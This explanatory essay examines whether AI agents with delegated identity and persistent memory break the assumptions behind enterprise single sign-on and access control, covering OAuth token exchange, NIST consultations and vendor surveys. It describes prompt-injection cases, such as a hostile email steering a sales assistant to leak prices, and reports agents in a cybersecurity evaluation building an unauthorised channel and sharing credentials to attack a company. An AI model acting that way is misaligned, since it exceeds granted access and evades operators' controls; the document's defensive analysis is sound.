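# Do AI agents with persistent memory and delegated identity change the threat model for enterprise single sign-on and access control?

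## How single sign-on and access control work, and what they assume

Single sign-on (SSO) lets a person sign in once, at a central service, and then use many applications without signing in to each. Access control is the broader term for the rules and mechanisms that determine which people and programs may see or change what. Companies use both to protect their mail, contracts, customer records and source code.

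In recent years companies have begun to connect AI agents to the same applications. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal someone has set. Agents usually work under an employee's sign-in, and many keep information from one session to the next. Security teams therefore have to ask whether their threat model still fits. A threat model is a statement of what an organisation protects, from whom, through which entry points, and what it assumes to be trustworthy. Specialists disagree on whether agents need a new threat model or only bring old identity problems at a larger scale. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how sign-in and permission work for people.

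### Who is asking, and what they may do

Suppose a company gives a sales manager an AI assistant connected to her mail, calendar, documents, team chat, the customer database and the code repository. Authentication establishes who is making a request, as when she types her password and confirms a prompt on her phone. Authorisation determines what she may do, such as edit customer accounts in her own region but only read the others. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, a widely used sign-in standard, defines authentication as reaching "sufficient confidence in the binding between the Entity and the presented Identity". Because confidence comes in degrees, a company can accept a password for the canteen menu but require a hardware key for payroll.

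Both steps concern a principal, which is a person or piece of software that a system can identify and grant permissions to. *Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) V2.0 Technical Overview* (Ragouzis, Hughes and colleagues, 2008) already allowed the subject of a sign-in statement to be a company or a computer. Identities for software now far outnumber those for people. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in enterprises that found 144 for every human one.

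Many applications grant permissions by role, so that every regional sales manager gets the same ones, or by attributes such as department and location. Large companies often move this decision out of the application. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes the usual arrangement. A policy enforcement point, such as a gateway, intercepts each request. A separate service decides whether to allow it, using rules that the security team maintains in one place, and the enforcement point carries out the decision.

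### One sign-in, step by step

SSO across different websites needed a common standard because early products recorded sign-ins in cookies, small pieces of data that a browser stores for a website. Browsers never send one domain's cookies to another, so a customer database on another domain could not recognize a sign-in at the company's own portal. Vendors worked around this with proprietary mechanisms, which Ragouzis and colleagues considered sometimes viable inside one enterprise but impractical between business partners. SAML replaced these mechanisms with a shared message format.

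Single sign-on involves a user, an identity provider and an application. The identity provider is the company service that checks who someone is and confirms their identity to other applications. The application acts on the information the identity provider sends. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes detailed rules for this exchange, most recently in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025). Its chapter *Common Federation Requirements* requires the operators of the two services to have a trust agreement, which sets the terms on which they connect, and to exchange cryptographic keys and identifiers so that each can recognise the other's messages.

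When a sales manager opens the customer database in her browser, the application finds no session for her and redirects the browser to the identity provider to authenticate her. The identity provider checks her password and the phone prompt. If she has already signed in that morning to read her mail, the identity provider still holds a live session for her and can skip the check. The "single" in single sign-on refers only to this reuse of an earlier sign-in. An application that needs more certainty can ask how long ago she last authenticated and request a fresh check.

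A consumer might now see a page asking whether to share her name and address with the application. Employees seldom see one, because NIST expects the organisation to consent for all its users and record that consent as a list of approved applications.

The identity provider (IdP) then creates an assertion, a signed statement about the sign-in. NIST's *General-Purpose IdPs* requires each assertion to identify its issuer and the application it is meant for, and to give the time of issue and the period in which the application may accept it. It must also include the time the person last authenticated and a unique identifier, so that an attacker cannot replay an old assertion. A digital signature covers the whole assertion. A typical assertion identifies the user as John Doe, gives his email address and records that he authenticated with a password, but the password itself is never sent to the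 application.

When the assertion reaches the database, the database checks its signature, intended recipient and dates, finds or creates an account for the manager, and opens its own session. The identity provider has no part in what she does in the database after that. In one NIST example an assertion is valid for five minutes, but the application's session usually lasts much longer. She may edit four hundred records during that session, while the identity provider's log records only that she signed in.

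OpenID Connect does the same job in a newer format. Instead of an assertion, it uses an ID Token, a compact signed record that must include the issuer, the person's identifier, the intended application, the expiry time and the time of issue. The standard is settled enough that the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunication agency, adopted it as a recommendation, *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (2025).

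### Letting software in without the password

OAuth addresses a different problem, which is how to let a program reach data that a person keeps in another application. People used to give the program their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused. The program had to store the password, typically in clear text, and it gained far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The user could not cut off one program without cutting off all of them, and a break-in at any one program exposed the password and all the data it protected. In Hardt's example of how OAuth avoids this, a photo-printing service gets access to a customer's stored photos without learning her username or password.

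The sales manager goes through the same procedure when she connects her assistant to her calendar. The assistant sends her browser to the authorisation server, the service that issues credentials for the calendar, and includes its own identifier and the permissions it is requesting. The server authenticates her, in a company often through SSO, and shows her a consent page. Once she approves, the server sends her browser back to the assistant with a short code. The assistant exchanges the code directly with the server for an access token, a credential that lets software call an application's interface for a limited time and purpose. The token therefore never passes through the browser, where other software on her machine might pick it up.

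From then on, the assistant presents the access token with each request to the calendar, which checks the token and answers. The token also has a scope, a label listing the kinds of action it permits, such as reading or creating events. Hardt lets whoever runs the authorisation server define the scopes, so one application may offer a dozen narrow ones and another only "read" and "write".

Access tokens expire, so to spare the user a new consent page every hour, the authorisation server may also issue a refresh token. The assistant can trade this for a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one, and never sends it to the calendar. The assistant can therefore keep renewing its access while the sales manager is on holiday. OAuth also has a mode that involves no user, in which the program authenticates as itself to reach data under its own control or data that someone has arranged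 for it to access.

SAML and OpenID Connect identify the signed-in user to an application, while OAuth gives a program limited access to an application. The OpenID Foundation built OpenID Connect on top of OAuth because OAuth by itself cannot convey anything about a user's authentication. A calendar that receives a valid token from the assistant can use it to check that access was granted and has not expired, but not whether the manager is at her desk or wanted this particular request.

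### What an agent is made of

An agent runs in a loop. The model receives a goal and some background and produces text, which may include a structured request for an action. The surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model decides on the next step, until it judges the goal met. South writes that an agent is, to the services it calls, a client application like any other, and that OAuth suits it well enough as long as it works inside one company while the user waits. Otsuka and colleagues rate SAML a failure for agents because it assumes a session and a human at a browser. The larger difference from older clients is the input. A conventional program receives button clicks and completed forms, which have one meaning, whereas an agent may receive a forwarded email thread and the words "sort this out", and has to work out what the user has authorised.

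Tools are the functions through which an agent acts. Most are wrappers around an application's existing interfaces, each with a written description of what it does and what inputs it needs so that a model can pick the right one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources, is the most widely adopted way of offering them. MCP's designers initially left out authentication, then added it using the current version of OAuth after the community complained. The standard governs the connection between the agent and the MCP server, the program that offers the tools. South wrote in late 2025 that the server's sign-in to the application behind it, such as a customer database, was still largely handled by custom code.

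Persistent memory is information an agent stores in one session and uses in later ones. A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next by default, so developers add an external file or database. The agent writes facts, preferences and summaries to it, and the surrounding program later retrieves whatever seems relevant and adds it as text to the model's input, alongside the new request. Otsuka and colleagues treat the default lack of memory as a problem for identity, because it leaves nothing stable to attach a continuing identity to. For access control, the problem is instead that an agent with memory can still use what it read under one sign-in after that sign-in has ended.

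Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. It is possible because the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, an incoming email and a retrieved note all reach the model as text, and models do not reliably distinguish commands from content. A stranger could send the sales manager an email that tells any assistant processing it to reply with the current discount table. She does not have to click on anything or even open the message. The attacker does not need to steal a password or token, because the assistant already holds valid ones.

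On an ordinary Monday, the manager types "get me ready for Thursday's meeting with the Rotterdam client". The assistant finds the meeting in the calendar, searches her mail for the client's name, opens the draft contract and reads a chat thread in which colleagues argue about price. It then pulls the account's history from the customer database and checks the code repository to see whether a feature the client was promised is finished. It writes a two-page briefing and saves a note that this client dislikes phone calls. To carry out this one request, the assistant has sent six applications a properly issued token with a suitable scope for each.

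### Six assumptions

Because of how sign-ins and grants work, companies assume six things about the people and programs inside their systems. Several of these assumptions had already failed in known ways before anyone deployed an agent.

1. Logs show who acted. When the customer database records a change under the sales manager's name, an investigator takes it that she made the change. Password sharing had already undermined this, because a program that signed in with her password looked exactly like her. Agents often recreate the problem with better credentials. South reports that applications frequently log a call by an agent just as they would log the user's own, although token exchange, a later extension of OAuth, can produce a token that names both. In figures that Otsuka and colleagues take from another source, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right,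 and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, fixed secrets that several programs or people use in common. A log entry under a shared key does not identify anybody.

2. The identity provider sees each connection. It does see every single sign-on, since each one starts with an assertion it has signed. An OAuth grant can escape it. If the calendar's vendor runs its own authorisation server, an employee can approve an outside program there, and the company's identity provider will have recorded only that she signed in to the calendar. This was a weakness well before agents, and any employee who had let a scheduling service read her appointments was an instance of it. NIST's rules do not close the gap. They mention that an application might receive access to something like a subscriber's calendar during sign-in, and place such access outside their scope.

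3. The person who signed in chooses the actions. With conventional software this was mostly true, because somebody had to press the button. The exceptions were narrow. Hardt's security advice covers cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile web page causes a signed-in user's browser to send a request she never intended, and web developers have standard defences against it. An agent departs from the assumption in normal use, even with no attacker around, since the manager sets a goal and the model picks the steps.

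4. What was read in one session does not govern the next. Reading a contract on Monday has no effect on what the calendar does on Tuesday. This was probably the soundest of the six. Something like an exception is the forwarding rule that an intruder leaves behind in a mailbox, which goes on copying messages after the intruder has lost access. But such a rule is a setting. An administrator can list the rules in a mailbox and delete the bad one, and nobody creates a forwarding rule merely by reading an email.

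5. Withdrawing access ends exposure. It often did not. When an identity provider ends someone's session, NIST notes, her sessions at the applications do not necessarily end with it, so an employee dismissed at noon may still have the customer database open at one. Accounts can linger for much longer. Under the commonest arrangement an application first learns that a user exists when she first signs in, and unless the identity provider sends word that she has left, the application keeps her account and her personal data, as a target for attackers. NIST lets applications clear out such accounts after a period of disuse, and suggests 120 days for one that people use weekly and perhaps five years for one they use annually. Better repairs exist, among them signals between the identity provider and its applications, and SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts automatically. All of them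 act on accounts and sessions. None reaches a copy that someone has already made.

6. Each application can decide on permissions by itself. NIST's federation rules end at the point where the application knows who the user is, and leave the details of authorisation to others. In practice the mail system rules on mail and the customer database on customers. That already left a hole for people. A salesperson about to join a competitor could export her client list, which the database permitted, and send it to a private address, which the mail system permitted, and neither system was in a position to judge the two acts together. Companies lived with this partly because copying data from one system to another took a person some effort and the person could lose her job over it. The sales manager's assistant moves text between six systems every time it prepares a briefing.

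## What it would mean for the threat model to change

Several of the six assumptions had failed before agents arrived, so an agent violating one of them is not enough reason for a company to rewrite its threat model. Agents might make known attacks more frequent, remove something the company relied on, or add a party it has to defend against. Each of these changes calls for a different response, and people who disagree about agents often have different changes in mind.

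### Three kinds of change

In the mildest change, companies face known attacks with known defences, but agents raise the number of attempts or the damage each one does. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* (Fisher and Galluzzo, August 2026) gives several examples, including API keys that stay valid indefinitely. Anyone who finds a copy of such a key can use it, and developers leave copies in configuration files and logs. An agent that carries keys between tools and networks adds places where one can leak. The defence is to use short-lived tokens that work at a single application, preferably tied to a cryptographic key that the caller must prove it holds. Security teams recommended the same defence before agents. In a filing to NIST, a subgroup of the OpenID Foundation (2026) said that the sharing of credentials between people and agents is the most pressing threat to agent systems today,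 ahead of any novel exploit.

A second possibility is that a trust assumption stops holding, so that every control works as designed but protects less than the company thinks. When a stranger's email gets the sales manager's assistant to send out the discount table, the sign-in, the token and its scopes are all in order. The company's only mistake was believing that the person who signed in chose the actions. Stronger sign-in would not help, because nobody impersonated her at sign-in. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, regards access control for software as a long-standing concern, but sees a distinct challenge in agents because they interpret, while traditional software executes predefined instructions.

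The most drastic change would be to treat the agent itself as an adversary. In the discount-table attack, the adversary is the stranger, and the assistant is only the route. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, asks companies to make this change. Its filing to NIST describes a "synthetic insider threat", an agent that uses properly granted access to pursue aims its owners do not share. Companies already plan for human insiders, such as the salesperson who exports her client list before leaving, but the institute argues that the usual ways of catching them would miss an agent. Colleagues don't meet an agent in person, so they cannot notice it behaving oddly, and it could gather data and credentials through many small steps, each of which the rules allow. The threat of dismissal, which restrains most employees, also has no obvious equivalent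 for an agent.

Most of the evidence for agents as adversaries comes from outside office work. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another during cybersecurity evaluations, but they set up an unauthorised communication channel, and around 700 then joined the attack. They found working credentials and shared access information. Because this was a test of hacking skill, it is weak evidence of how often an office assistant preparing a client briefing would do such things. It does show that agents can get past limits their operators believed were in place.

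Fisher and Galluzzo describe a more ordinary way the same harm could occur. An agent with a legitimate goal may try several ways to reach it, and even with strictly limited permissions it may exploit a vulnerability or pick up a credential that someone left behind. A company that accepts this possibility has to include its own software among the parties that may try to get around its controls, even if it doesn't consider the software hostile.

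### The argument in three premises

Most of the dispute is about trust assumptions. The case that agents have changed the threat model in this respect rests on three premises:

1. Companies' access controls rest on the six assumptions.
2. Agents break those assumptions in ordinary use, with no attacker and no careless administrator involved.
3. No configuration of the existing controls restores them.

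If all three premises hold, a company can follow every published rule for managing identities and still be exposed. Each premise has critics. The premises are also more convincing for some of the six assumptions than for others, so it is usually a mistake to accept or reject the whole argument.

### Zero trust and the first premise

Security architects rejected part of the first premise years ago with an approach called zero trust. In older corporate networks, a computer that had got inside could reach most things without further checks. Zero trust removes that privilege. NIST set out the approach in 2020 in SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying SP 800-207, among other guidelines, in a NIST project on agents.

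Under zero trust, coming from a particular network does not make a request trusted. Every resource sits behind a policy enforcement point, and the decision service evaluates the caller's identity, the state of the caller's device, and the sensitivity of the resource. Permission to use one resource does not carry over to the next, and the service can re-evaluate a permission during a session.

Zero trust removes several of the six assumptions, at least by design. A single sign-in no longer settles access for the day, so the company can cut someone off sooner. A common policy service takes part in access decisions, so applications no longer decide alone. Traffic is supposed to pass an enforcement point, so a connection that nobody can see counts as a defect.

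Access control still relies on the assumptions that the signed-in person chooses the actions and that what she read in one session does not govern the next. When the hijacked assistant requests the discount table, it has a known identity, a healthy device and permission to read the table. The decision service can establish whether this principal may make this request now, but it cannot determine why the request was made. Monitoring for unusual behaviour might catch the theft, but reading prices and sending email are normal activities for this assistant.

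Many companies also practice zero trust only in part. Fisher and Galluzzo note that companies increasingly adopt it, but that granting permissions only when they are needed and keeping permanent privileges to a minimum are far from universal. The first premise is therefore probably true of most companies in practice. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), in an overview of filings to NIST on agent security, records a proposal by Ericsson, the telecoms manufacturer, to treat agents as "new insiders" under zero trust. The proposal keeps the architecture but changes who counts as a potential threat within it.

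### Who breaks the assumptions

The second premise is that agents themselves cause the failure. Fisher and Galluzzo's post contains evidence for and against this. It covers five bad practices: sharing credentials with an agent, giving it long-lived keys, granting it broad access, running it under an employee's local account, and relying too heavily on human approval. They write that many of the resulting problems have "plagued identity management systems for decades". By this reasoning, the logs stop showing who acted because an employee shared her password, as people did before agents. A commenter under the post agreed that the problems are old, and added that people choose each bad practice because it is the fastest way to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon.

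The second premise requires that agents create problems good practice cannot fix. If bad practice were the only cause, a well-run company could give every agent its own credentials and narrow permissions, and its assumptions would still hold. But Fisher and Galluzzo also write that agents generate novel challenges. An agent working from a broad instruction may use a tool or data source nobody expected, and they give the deletion of an entire dataset as a possible result. An administrator can reduce the damage by granting less access, but the model would still select steps that the employee did not choose.

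So the premise is weak for the assumption that logs show who acted, because deploying the agent differently removes most of the problem. It is strong for the assumption that the signed-in person chooses the actions, because companies use agents so that people don't have to. It is also strong for the assumption that sessions are separate, because developers add persistent memory so that one session will influence the next.

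### Configure, extend or replace

Thivaharan Kalyanasundaram of WSO2, a company that makes identity software, accepts more of the argument than his conclusion might suggest. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a 2026 position paper, goes through the ways in which companies now fit agents into existing systems and finds each of them inadequate:

- An agent that runs inside the user's own session has all her permissions, however narrow its task.
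- A service account, meant for stable connections between machines, separates the two but typically has no owner and no expiry date.
- A workload identity, which cryptographically identifies a running piece of software, establishes which service is calling but not for whom.
- A browser plugin may have no identity of its own, so administrators cannot list it or revoke it.

None of these can be configured to solve the problem well. Kalyanasundaram wants each agent to be a principal in its own right, with a unique identity and a person or team who answers for it. He argues that the industry can get there by extending OAuth, OpenID Connect and SCIM, with wholly new mechanisms only as a last resort. SCIM, for instance, lets an organisation add its own fields to an account record, so a company could store each agent's owner and model version and then look up every agent that belongs to a given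 team. Okta, a large identity provider, similarly calls for "first-class digital identities" for agents in a filing cited in the Technology Policy Institute's overview.

Whether this position denies the third premise depends on what "existing controls" means. If it means the products a company has today, Kalyanasundaram agrees that no configuration is enough. If it also includes the standards behind them and the extensions now in preparation, he thinks they can meet most of the need.

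Others doubt that better identity management solves the real problem. One commenter on the NIST post wrote that identity management cannot simply be extended to agents, because permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, makes a related point in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). He recommends short-lived credentials and a proxy that attaches them to each request so that the agent never holds them. These measures protect the credential, but he says neither stops a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has.

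Kalyanasundaram has a partial answer. In May 2025 researchers showed that a malicious entry on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, could hijack an AI assistant and make it leak data from the user's private repositories. He argues that tokens restricted to a single purpose would have limited the damage even though the injected instruction got through. This is persuasive when the stolen data has little to do with the task, but less so for the sales manager. Her assistant needs both the client's emails and the price terms to prepare for the Rotterdam meeting, so even with a token limited to that task, an assistant hijacked by a hostile email would still have access to the prices.

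Extended standards can therefore re-establish who acted and limit the harm when someone other than the user steers the agent, but they do not give the user back control of each step. Kalyanasundaram lists this as an open problem. Authorisation for people assumes that someone can consent in the moment, and authorisation for conventional software assumes predictable behaviour, but agents meet neither condition.

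Some proposals would start again with a new design. Aegis Labs (2026), in a submission to NIST, argues that agents are a third class of actor beside people and service accounts, and need their own authorisation model. A commenter from the company Hushmesh called for a new architectural foundation for a different reason, that an agent inherits every weakness of the organisation that runs it, including its administrators and its handling of keys. In this view, anyone who deals with the agent has to trust all of that, and there is more to trust as agents from several organisations combine. The argument is strongest between companies. Inside one company, where the same identity provider authenticates everyone, employees and applications already share those dependencies.

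The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, reached a more limited conclusion. According to Biometric Update, its working group planned to add agents to its existing catalogue of identity risks but found that it needed a separate one. Anyone can create an agent without a standard process for issuing credentials, copy it many times, and run it for seconds or indefinitely. The group also describes "identity drift", where an agent's capabilities grow but its level of authorisation stays the same. A company could still use Kantara's list while following Kalyanasundaram's programme, because a separate list of risks does not imply separate protocols.

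All of these parties have a stake in the answer. WSO2 and Okta sell products that use the current standards, and Aegis Labs and Hushmesh promote their own designs.

### What NIST asked, and what it heard

NIST has asked for opinions on agents twice in 2026, through different offices. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published in February by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, covers identity and authorisation inside enterprises and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. Several of its questions are about who an agent is and how it proves this, which existing standards at least partly address. Other questions go beyond those standards, including how to establish least privilege (no more access than the job requires) when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

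The paper raises the question of how a company should judge the sensitivity of combined information when an agent gains access to new tools and data, and how it should decide whether the user may see the combined answer. This bears directly on the assumption that each application can make access decisions by itself. The paper also raises the question of how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds, which assumes that some will.

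None of the paper's questions address persistent memory, including what should happen to information that an agent keeps after a session ends. The paper does propose tracking the origin of prompts and input data, which would help.

The concept paper drew around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Galluzzo's conference remarks reported in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST has published a summary of the responses. Galluzzo said the community is divided over whether standards should develop by evolution or revolution, and that the evolutionary camp is larger. This reflects the views of people who chose to respond, many of whom presumably had products to defend.

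NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the other consultation, which covered the security of agents in general. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement that agents present novel threats, and equally wide agreement that established security principles remain relevant but need adaptation. Both can be true, since a threat can be new because an old assumption has failed, while granting as little access as possible still limits the damage.

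In October 2026 NIST turned the responses to the concept paper into ten design tenets for agent identity, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Each agent gets its own accountable identity, minimal and revocable access, and a tamper-evident record of its actions. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, so that a successful injection cannot enlarge its permissions. NIST builds on existing identity practice throughout, which places it with the extenders. It acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

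## Acting as the user, for the user, or as itself

Whether a log shows who acted depends on whose credentials the agent presents. Suppose the sales manager's assistant, updating records after the Rotterdam meeting, raises the client's discount in the customer database from 10% to 15%. A month later, the finance team wants to know who changed it. The company could have connected the assistant in any of four ways, and its choice determines what the team can find out.

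| How the assistant connects | What the database receives | What its log records | Who has to answer for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the manager's own credentials | A request from the manager | The manager's name | The manager, even if she knew nothing about it |
| With a shared service account or API key | A request from a general-purpose account | The account's name, with no person and no particular agent | The account's owner, if it has one |
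| Under delegation | A request from the assistant on the manager's behalf | Both names, if the database stores them | The manager for what she authorised, and the team that runs the assistant for how it behaved |
| Under its own identity, with its own permissions | A request from the assistant | The assistant's name | The person or team registered as its owner |

An assistant that uses the manager's own credentials is impersonating her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), a standard for trading one token for another, defines impersonation as one principal holding another's rights within some defined context, so that nobody there can tell the two apart. This includes sharing a password, but also using a token that works at one application for one hour, if nothing in the token identifies the agent. In the extreme case, an agent operates a web browser, typing and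 clicking in the manager's signed-in session, and South considers its actions nearly impossible to distinguish from hers. If finance blames the manager for something the agent did, the database's log won't help her, and she would need other evidence, such as proof that she was on a flight at the time.

A shared service account hides both the user and the agent. The log might show that "crm-integration" changed the discount, when six agents and two older scripts all use that account. To find which one made the change, an investigator has to match times in the log against the records of the systems that run them. Access also depends on the account's permissions, not the user's, so a trainee who asks an agent on that account a question can get an answer drawn from records the trainee isn't allowed to open.

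Under delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity, and each request identifies both the assistant and the user. The company can then write a rule that would be impossible under impersonation. The database can let the manager change discounts herself but refuse the change when the assistant makes it for her.

An agent with its own identity and permissions works more like a new colleague, and the database checks only what the agent may do. This suits work that belongs to no single user, such as a weekly search for duplicate records. South expects that companies will mostly extend service accounts in the near term, adding details such as the agent's model, provider and version. Microsoft and Okta already sell identity management for agents, but the vendors' systems don't work well together.

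An agent also needs a way to prove this identity without a stored secret that someone could copy. Otsuka and colleagues rate the related standards WIMSE and SPIFFE as the most mature option. In the main implementation of SPIFFE, the service that issues credentials first checks properties of the running program, such as which software image it started from, so another program on the same machine cannot simply request the same credential. The check identifies the program but doesn't guarantee what it will do next. Because an agent has no legal standing, someone has to be on record as its owner so that the log entry can be traced to someone accountable. The log also won't show that the manager asked for the change, though the agent's own records might.

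The ordinary OAuth connection, in which the manager approves the assistant on a consent page, can end up as either impersonation or delegation. A token can carry the assistant's client identifier in a field called "client_id". If the database reads and logs that field, finance gets something close to delegation. South still finds a client identifier inadequate as an agent's identity, because it conveys little and does not distinguish an agent from ordinary software. MCP made this worse by letting any client register itself automatically with a server, which can leave many clients with no link to an accountable developer or company.

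### What the database finds in the token

Many applications accept tokens in a format called JSON Web Token, a signed set of labelled fields. If the assistant impersonates the manager, the database might receive a token with these contents, simplified from the examples that Jones and colleagues give:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "exp": 1791370800,
  "scope": "accounts.read accounts.write",
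  "sub": "sales-manager"
}
```

The fields give the issuer of the token, the application it is for (its "audience"), the time it expires in seconds since the start of 1970, the permitted kinds of action, and the subject, meaning the person the token is about. The manager's own program for editing accounts could present an identical token. Under delegation the token has one more field, "act", for the actor:

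```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "exp": 1791370800,
  "scope": "accounts.read accounts.write",
  "sub": "sales-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "briefing-assistant-0417"
  }
}
```

To get such a token, the assistant sends the authorisation server two tokens, one representing the manager and one representing itself. In the impersonation example from Jones and colleagues, the client sends only the user's token, and the new token cannot name an actor. Sending both tokens does not guarantee delegation, since under the standard the server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties. The manager's token can include a "may_act" field listing who may act for her, and the server can check the assistant against it. The server should also authenticate the assistant, because otherwise anyone who steals one of the manager's tokens could exchange it for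 others.

The company decides how precisely the "act" field identifies an agent. Otsuka and colleagues point out that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. A name such as "briefing-assistant" identifies the kind of agent, while "briefing-assistant-0417" could help an investigator find the records of a single run.

Some system also has to log both the user and the agent. South suggests doing this at the policy enforcement point, which works even when the application behind it is too old to process tokens that name both. A gateway can accept such a token, record both names, and pass the request on with the simple API key that the old application expects. The application's own log would then contain only the key, so the finance team would have to know to check the gateway's log.

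With a delegated token on file, finance can tell that the assistant made the change under the manager's authority, but not whether she typed "give them 15%" or the assistant took the figure from the client's email. Otsuka and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of MCP, noting that a tool call carries no verifiable link to the consent or policy decision behind it and that the records of one task are scattered across the logs of separate tools. To find out, finance would need the assistant's own record of the conversation, if someone kept it.

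### How companies give agents credentials today

The best figures on current practice come from surveys that vendors paid for. Postman, which sells tools for building and managing APIs, surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026), about a third of the companies give each agent its own identity. Three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other program, and about four in ten have not worked out how to handle agents' credentials and identity.

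Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a smaller survey of 228 IT and security professionals, conducted in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In the survey, 52% of organisations used workload identities for their agents, 43% used shared service accounts, and 31% let agents run under a person's identity, with some organisations doing more than one of these. Most respondents (68%) could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026) reports from the same survey that only 18% base an agent's access on the agent's own permissions. The others more often use preset rules, the permissions of the person asking, or a shared account.

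Strata Identity, another identity vendor, paid for a survey on the same terms in September and October 2025. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that 44% of its 285 respondents used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. Strata Identity overstates these figures by presenting them as current use, and adds 35% for shared service accounts. Only 28% of respondents could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments.

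These percentages do not describe companies in general. In Aembit's survey, 85% of organisations ran agents in production, compared with a quarter in Postman's. Either Aembit's smaller survey reached companies that were further along, or people mean different things by "agent". The figures Otsuka and colleagues quote on agents as principals and on shared API keys appear to come from Gravitee (2026), which sells a platform for managing agents. The shared-key figure may cover only agents that authenticate to one another. All these vendors profit if buyers are worried. Still, borrowed and shared credentials were common in all the surveys, which fits what NIST's specialists and the OpenID Foundation's subgroup described without giving percentages.

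Better organisation does not seem to stop companies from letting agents share credentials. Postman found that companies that design their APIs before the software around them were more likely to keep an inventory of agents and to give each one an owner and an identity. Yet 43.2% of these companies let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that do not work this way at all. The reason may be that the API-first companies run many more agents, but Postman claims only a correlation and warns that executives and directors are overrepresented in that group.

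It is also often unclear who in a company is accountable for an agent. In the Aembit survey, 28% said the security team has primary responsibility for agents' identity and access, 21% said developers, and 19% said IT. Only 9% said the team that manages identities for everyone else.

None of these headline figures measures how many companies use tokens that name both the user and the agent, so they don't show how widespread delegation is.

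### Agents that hand work to other agents

Suppose the company does use delegation, and the briefing assistant gives the Rotterdam contract to a second agent that specialises in contracts. That agent asks a third to find the clauses on price, and the third opens the document store. Jones and colleagues provide for this by nesting one "act" field inside another:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
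  "aud": "document-store",
  "sub": "sales-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "clause-finder",
    "act": {
      "sub": "contract-reader",
      "act": {
        "sub": "briefing-assistant"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor, the clause finder, is the one making the request, and the most deeply nested is the agent that started the chain. An investigator can follow the work back from the document store to the manager. But the standard allows the document store to consider only the fields about the token itself and the current actor when deciding on access, and treats earlier actors as "informational only". A company would violate the standard if its document store refused every request that had passed through the contract reader.

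Even as a record, the chain depends on everyone following the procedure. If the contract reader passes its own token to the clause finder, the document store logs the contract reader instead of the clause finder. The authorisation server also has to add each agent to the chain at each exchange, which the standard leaves to the server's policy. The document store can check the issuing server's signature on the last token, but it has no separate proof that the earlier steps happened as listed. This may be good enough inside one company, where the same server handles every exchange and the company already trusts it.

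It is much weaker when the contract reader belongs to an outside law firm with its own server and way of naming agents. South wants the last application in a chain to be able to cryptographically verify the whole path back to the original user. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but that no production-ready standard supports such verification across several steps. One attempt, an early draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, still had the placeholder "TODO Security" in place of a security analysis. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that the existing specifications supply useful parts, notably the "act" field, but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types or to classify actors by type. This proposal is also an individual draft, set to expire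 on 1 November 2026.

A chain should narrow authority at each step as well as record it, but a company could manage either one without the other.

### One agent for a whole team

South gives the example of a finance chief who has an agent answer questions in a team's chat channel. The agent has her permissions, including access to salary data. Someone in the channel asks why the payroll budget rose, and the agent's reply discloses a colleague's pay to everyone there. A delegated token would have correctly recorded the finance chief as subject and the agent as actor, but it would not have prevented the disclosure, because it identifies only the user the agent acts for and not the dozen people who read the reply.

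Using the permissions of whoever asked the question does not help much either. If the finance chief asks, the reply still goes to the whole channel. The safe rule is to use only permissions that every reader shares. In a channel with the sales manager, a trainee and an outside contractor, that might leave so little that the agent would be useless to the manager. Somebody would also have to recalculate the shared permissions whenever a person joined, and new members can often read messages posted before they arrived.

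South finds no standard method for calculating this overlap and no popular protocol that supports shared agents. OAuth was designed for software acting for one person. Permissions based on attributes, such as a person's department and a document's sensitivity, can address the problem, but South warns that they are complex to implement.

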